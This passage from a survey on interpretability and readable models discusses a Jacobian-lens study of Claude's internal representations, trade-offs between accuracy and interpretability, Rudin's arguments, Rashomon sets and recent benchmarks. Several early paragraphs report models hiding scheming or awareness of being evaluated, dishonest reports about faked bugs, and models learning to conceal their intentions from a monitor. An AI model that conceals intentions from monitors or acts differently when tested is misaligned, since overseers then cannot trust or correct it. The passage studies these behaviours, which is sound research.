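| Question with an unstated intermediate fact: matching new answer ranked first | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the first task, the J-space component contained only 6 to 7% of the variance in the concept's representation but accounted for nearly all of the effect. A probe might have decoded the concept from the rest of the representation, but the model hardly used that part for the answer except through the J-space.

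Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a global workspace, after a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain. If the comparison holds, one representation should serve many purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, language and continent. But across 16 such kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked worst for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss consciousness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

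### What bypasses the readable part

A word in the J-lens list may have no effect on what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the lists whatever the task. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still continued it in fluent Spanish.

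In another test, the model had to break lines of text at a regular width, which requires keeping track of their length. No numbers appeared in the lists, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length instead, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer. The information was available in both cases, but when the model didn't have to report or reason about the length, it used the information in a form the lens doesn't read.

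A list with no worrying words therefore can't rule out a safety problem. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training might turn a harmful behaviour into a routine that bypasses the J-space. They still report useful results from safety tests, where words such as "leverage" and "fake" appeared in the list when the model's output showed no sign of scheming or of recognising an evaluation. Removing the model's representations of being in a test sometimes exposed hidden harmful behaviour.

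Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. This barely affected performance on text classification and multiple-choice questions, but accuracy on questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact fell to near zero with the heaviest removal. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the removal reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers infer that the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

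This comparison uses the same model and problems, and supports the idea that text can replace internal memory. It doesn't measure how much either form lowers task performance in an undamaged model.

The readable part of a vector is small. About 25 J-lens directions were typically active at once, and they explained less than 10% of the variation in the model's vectors. Choosing 25 words from 100,000, ignoring order, takes about 330 bits, which is the most that 20 tokens can carry. The strengths of the directions add some information, while overlap between related words removes some. Most of the 65,536 bits in the earlier example would remain unread.

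The lists also split "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document, into two separate words, because each direction corresponds to a single token. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to people, and most of those from the first third of the layers are noise, perhaps because the lens fails there. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main experiments used Anthropic's own models.

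Gurnee and colleagues also used training to change what the J-space contained. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to write reflections based on ethical principles. In later tests without a request to reflect, its average dishonesty score in reports about faked software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens directions linked to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25.

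Training here targeted written text, not the J-lens readout. Strong training against a monitor has taught models to conceal their intentions in written reasoning, and training a model to produce harmless readouts could teach it to conceal its intentions in the readouts too.

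## Whether a constraint must cost performance

Some readable designs have scored below their baselines, and others have matched or beaten them. Researchers still disagree about which result to expect. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that more interpretable models are generally less accurate, while *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls this trade-off contentious. A short mathematical argument against readable models does not settle the question, because it concerns the best possible models, while experiments compare the models that training finds.

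### The subset argument

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, state the argument for classifiers without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone can judge whether each model is readable, and that this judgement doesn't depend on the training data. Let $H$ be the set of all models under consideration, $H_I$ the readable ones among them, and $R(h)$ the probability that model $h$ misclassifies a new example. Then

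$$\min_{h \in H} R(h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in H_I} R(h).$$

The best model overall performs at least as well as the best readable model, because readable models are a subset of all models. The two perform equally well if one of the best models is readable. This can happen even if most models are unreadable, since a decision tree and a neural network can give the same answer to every input.

The argument also requires one set to contain the other. RetainEX received time data that its baseline lacked, so no choice of weights could have turned the baseline into RetainEX, and the inequality doesn't apply to that comparison.

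### Three sources of error

Training rarely finds the best model in a set, because it has limited data and an imperfect search procedure. Following Bottou and Bousquet, *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) splits the excess error of a trained model into three parts, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) applies a similar split to deep networks. Write $f^*$ for the best possible predictor, $f_H$ for the best model in $H$, $f_n$ for the model in $H$ that fits the $n$ training examples best, and $\hat f$ for the model that training produces. Then

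$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(f_H) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_H)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Approximation error arises when no model in the set can represent the task exactly. Estimation error comes from limited data, since the model that fits the examples best may not be the best on new ones. Optimisation error arises when training fails to find the model that fits the examples best.

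The subset argument covers only approximation error. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains that enlarging the set of models lowers approximation error but can raise estimation error through overfitting. A constraint shrinks the set, so it can raise approximation error and lower estimation error. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and true error for any model in the set. A constraint can't raise this limit, because the largest gap in a subset can't exceed the largest gap in the full set. Since this is only an upper limit, a constraint may lower the actual estimation error but isn't certain to.

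In this invented example, a constraint adds 1 percentage point of approximation error and removes 3 percentage points of estimation error, both measured as excess error.

| Model | Approximation | Estimation | Optimisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Constrained | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Unconstrained, 100 times the data | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Constrained, 100 times the data | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 4.3 |
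| Constrained and harder to train | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

With the original data, the constrained model does 2 points better than the unconstrained one, although the best model the constraint allows is 1 point worse than the best model without it. If a hundred times as much data cuts estimation error to a tenth, the constrained model does 0.7 points worse. The constraint also lowers performance if it makes training harder, as in the last row.

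Koul and colleagues probably ran into this last problem. They couldn't train good Atari agents that had discrete memory from the start, although their converted Pong network shows that such agents exist. Dziugaite and colleagues give a related example from logic, where it is intractable to find a short formula that explains the data but tractable to find a longer one.

This theory assumes that the training examples are independent draws from a fixed source. An agent's experience depends on its own actions, so the split is only a rough guide to reinforcement learning. In a simulator, an agent can gather as much experience as its developers' computing budget allows, which leaves less estimation error for a constraint to remove. A constraint could help more with a robot that learns from 50 demonstrations.

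### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She writes mainly about decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, and argues that explanations of black boxes mislead people and that accurate interpretable models often exist.

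Rudin usually uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of a black box's predictions. It can't reproduce all of them, or it could replace the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten. It can mislead even where it agrees, because it may use different inputs. For example, most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history, not race. But these are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation model could predict the same arrests from race and wrongly suggest that the original did too.

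This objection is strong against finite-state machines and decision trees copied from a network, because each is a separate model that could agree with the original by coincidence. It is weaker against the account of the Sokoban agent, which is incomplete but describes the agent's own channels and weights. Researchers tested that account by altering those channels and weights. Models designed to be readable can also mislead people. For example, Semantic HELM stored a ball as "miner".

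Rudin supports the claim that interpretable models can be accurate with a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 factors. Matching COMPAS doesn't show that the rules would match the most accurate complex model, however. Experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin herself writes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. She also cites more relevant studies, in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted new arrests about equally well.

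Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid suggests that interpretability can improve performance in a way that ordinary comparisons don't measure. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But because her team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Similarly, Delfosse and colleagues could repair their Pong agent because they had found the shortcut by reading its decision tree. Post-hoc analysis can also uncover such faults, so designs that aren't readable can benefit too.

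### Why many good models might include a simple one

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) observes that a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a reason to expect an interpretable one among them. They call the set of nearly equally accurate models the Rashomon set, after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. For a set of models $F$ with training loss $\hat L$,

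$$\hat R_{set}(F, \theta) = \{f \in F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta\},$$

where $\hat f$ here is the model with the lowest training loss and $\theta$ is the tolerance. If the best model makes 10% errors and the tolerance is 5 points, every model with at most 15% errors belongs to the set. The more models it contains, the better the chance that one of them is simple.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 possible models are accurate, and the simple models are a random selection from the 100,000. Each simple model has a 1% chance of being accurate, so the probability that none of 526 simple models is accurate is about $0.99^{526}$, or 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues' full guarantee also allows for chance in the training data, and they calculate that 526 simple models are enough for it to hold with at least 99% probability. If only 100 of the 100,000 models are accurate, the number rises to 5,156.

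Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that random selection is artificial. Another of their theorems instead assumes that every accurate complex model has a simple one close to it, and that small changes to a model cause only small changes in its loss. An agent that needs memory can violate both assumptions. In the Doom task, rules that depend only on the current image are simple, but they are far from the accurate policies, however many there are. Two policies that differ at a single step can also get very different scores if one takes the red armour too early.

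In experiments on 38 tabular datasets, Semenova and colleagues estimated what share of decision trees with seven levels came within 5 percentage points of the best error they had found. They also ran five standard algorithms of varying complexity on each dataset. Wherever the share was comparatively large, all five performed within about 5 points of one another. This suggests that a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed when very different algorithms do about equally well, which is quick to check. The check isn't conclusive, because the algorithms sometimes performed alike when the share was small.

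Even the large shares were only about $10^{-39}$ or $10^{-40}$ of all the trees. At $10^{-39}$, a random selection would need about $5 \times 10^{39}$ simple models to have a 99% chance of including an accurate one. Random selection is therefore a poor explanation for the accurate simple models found on these datasets, and the argument must depend on the closeness condition. Under the tolerance used, a simple model that loses 5 percentage points of accuracy still counts as nearly as good, although this loss is several times what RETAIN lost in predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit.

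### Images, control and the cost of searching

Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables in which every column has a meaning, such as age, and she limits her broadest claims to data of this kind. Semenova and colleagues also warn that the trees they used may not suit images. The Doom agent receives 21,504 numbers per image, none of which means much to a person on its own. A readable agent must first turn these numbers into named objects or concepts and then remember the right ones. Either step can add errors that don't arise with a table of meaningful columns.

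Rudin's example for images is a network with an added layer that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. The network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training images. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the original networks without the added layer. The network uses these comparisons to classify the photograph, but earlier layers, taken from an ordinary network, still determine what counts as similar. As in a concept bottleneck, people can read only the last part of the network. Classifying one photograph also requires no memory.

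Searching for a readable model can also be expensive. For rules and decision trees, Rudin proposes minimising

$$\text{share of training examples misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules or leaves}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, each additional rule must remove at least 1 percentage point of error. Finding the best rule list exactly is computationally hard in general. Rudin writes that checking every candidate, even for a fairly small dataset, might take a laptop until the end of the universe. For the Florida data, an algorithm called CORELS found the best list in under a minute, because its designers had proved theorems that let it skip most of the candidates.

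She concedes that readable models take expertise and computing time, and that many organisations lack suitable analysts. But she argues that when the stakes are high, the harm from a flawed model outweighs the extra work. Her argument is convincing for bail decisions, but a developer of video-game agents might reasonably disagree.

### The case for post-hoc work on grounds of scale

Poupart and colleagues argue that post-hoc analysis is more scalable and flexible than building agents to be readable. They say readable designs are hard to extend to many interacting agents or to large pre-trained world models, which predict how an environment will change. A rigid design may also fail to capture behaviour that emerges only when agents interact. Post-hoc methods may let researchers edit a trained policy without retraining it. They add that methods that copy the policy into a tree also struggle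 with complex models.

They support these claims by citing other work instead of measuring how the two approaches scale. Training language models with sparse weights takes a lot of compute, which is better evidence for their position, though it concerns only one kind of constraint. On the other side, Steerling-8B's developers report that the performance lost to its concept bottleneck doesn't grow with model size.

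Running an analysis on a large network is easier than explaining most of what the network does. The Jacobian lens leaves most of the variation in Claude's vectors unread, and even the small Sokoban network has unlabelled channels. When behaviour is emergent, a designer may not know in advance which concepts a group of agents will need, and an analyst who trains a probe must also name the concepts to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to name concepts in advance, but the features they find may not be real.

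### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of whether readability lowers performance would keep everything else equal and check that the model really is readable. It needs:

- The same inputs. If one agent receives object positions or elapsed times, so should the other.
- The same pretrained parts. If the readable agent uses CLIP, the baseline should have access to CLIP's output in a form that suits it.
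- Equal tuning effort. Rudin notes that tuning a single algorithm can change the results more than switching to another one, and that the pressure to report improvements encourages researchers to neglect their baselines. This can hide the cost of readability in papers that promote readable models and exaggerate it in papers that promote opaque ones.
- Equal compute, or scores at several compute budgets.
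- A task on which an agent without memory does clearly worse, if the comparison concerns memory.
- Several training runs of each design, with a confidence interval for the difference.
- A test of faithfulness, such as an intervention whose effect the explanation predicts. Without one, a design may give up performance for an explanation that is wrong.

The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing the readable model with an otherwise identical model that lacks the constraint measures the effect of the constraint. Someone deciding which system to deploy will also want to know how far the readable model falls behind the best opaque one, whatever its design.

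### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*XNNTab* (2025) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. XNNTab is a neural network for tabular data that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its features readable. Its developers compared it with other models on seven datasets, and the averages below are calculated from their results.

| Model | Readable | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | No | 0.827 |
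| Ordinary neural network | No | 0.806 |
| XNNTab | Yes | 0.809 |
| Single decision tree | Yes | 0.758 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.580 |

XNNTab did no worse on average than an ordinary neural network. It scored 0.019 lower than XGBoost on average and did worse on six of the seven datasets. The developers were testing their own method, so the tuning risk that Rudin describes applies here. Logistic regression, which is also interpretable, had a much lower average, so a single figure for "interpretable models" would mean little.

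*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black box plus explanations with a readable model that adds up one smooth curve per input. The black box had an AUC of 0.917 and the readable model 0.900, so readability reduced performance here. The researchers also built predictors from the black box's explanations, and these lost little accuracy. They conclude that a black box with explanations performs well on these datasets. But as Rudin objects, a predictor can be accurate without using the same inputs as the black box, so this test measures how informative the explanations are, not whether they describe the mechanism.

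The same work used LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one input. During development, the researchers found that reading the obvious entry in the software's output made every such model predict the black box's deviations in the wrong direction. They added an automatic check using a case whose correct direction they knew.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) evaluates 16 interpretable models on the full Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a large collection of tabular datasets, with systematic tuning and four-fold cross-validation. It examines which of these models do best and on what kinds of data, but doesn't measure how far they fall behind opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises two earlier studies that did address this gap. In one, opaque models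 were more accurate than readable ones by a limited amount on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks. The other, on public-policy problems, found no direct trade-off.

Rows in a table usually contain everything the model may use, so results like these provide little evidence of how much a readable memory reduces performance. Student records are a somewhat closer test, because a model has to pick out the useful events from a whole course. In *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System*, Braakman and colleagues found that attention-based policies for selecting these events could match the predictive performance of an earlier reinforcement-learning method while showing which events they had selected. The neural network's use of those events to make a prediction remains hidden.
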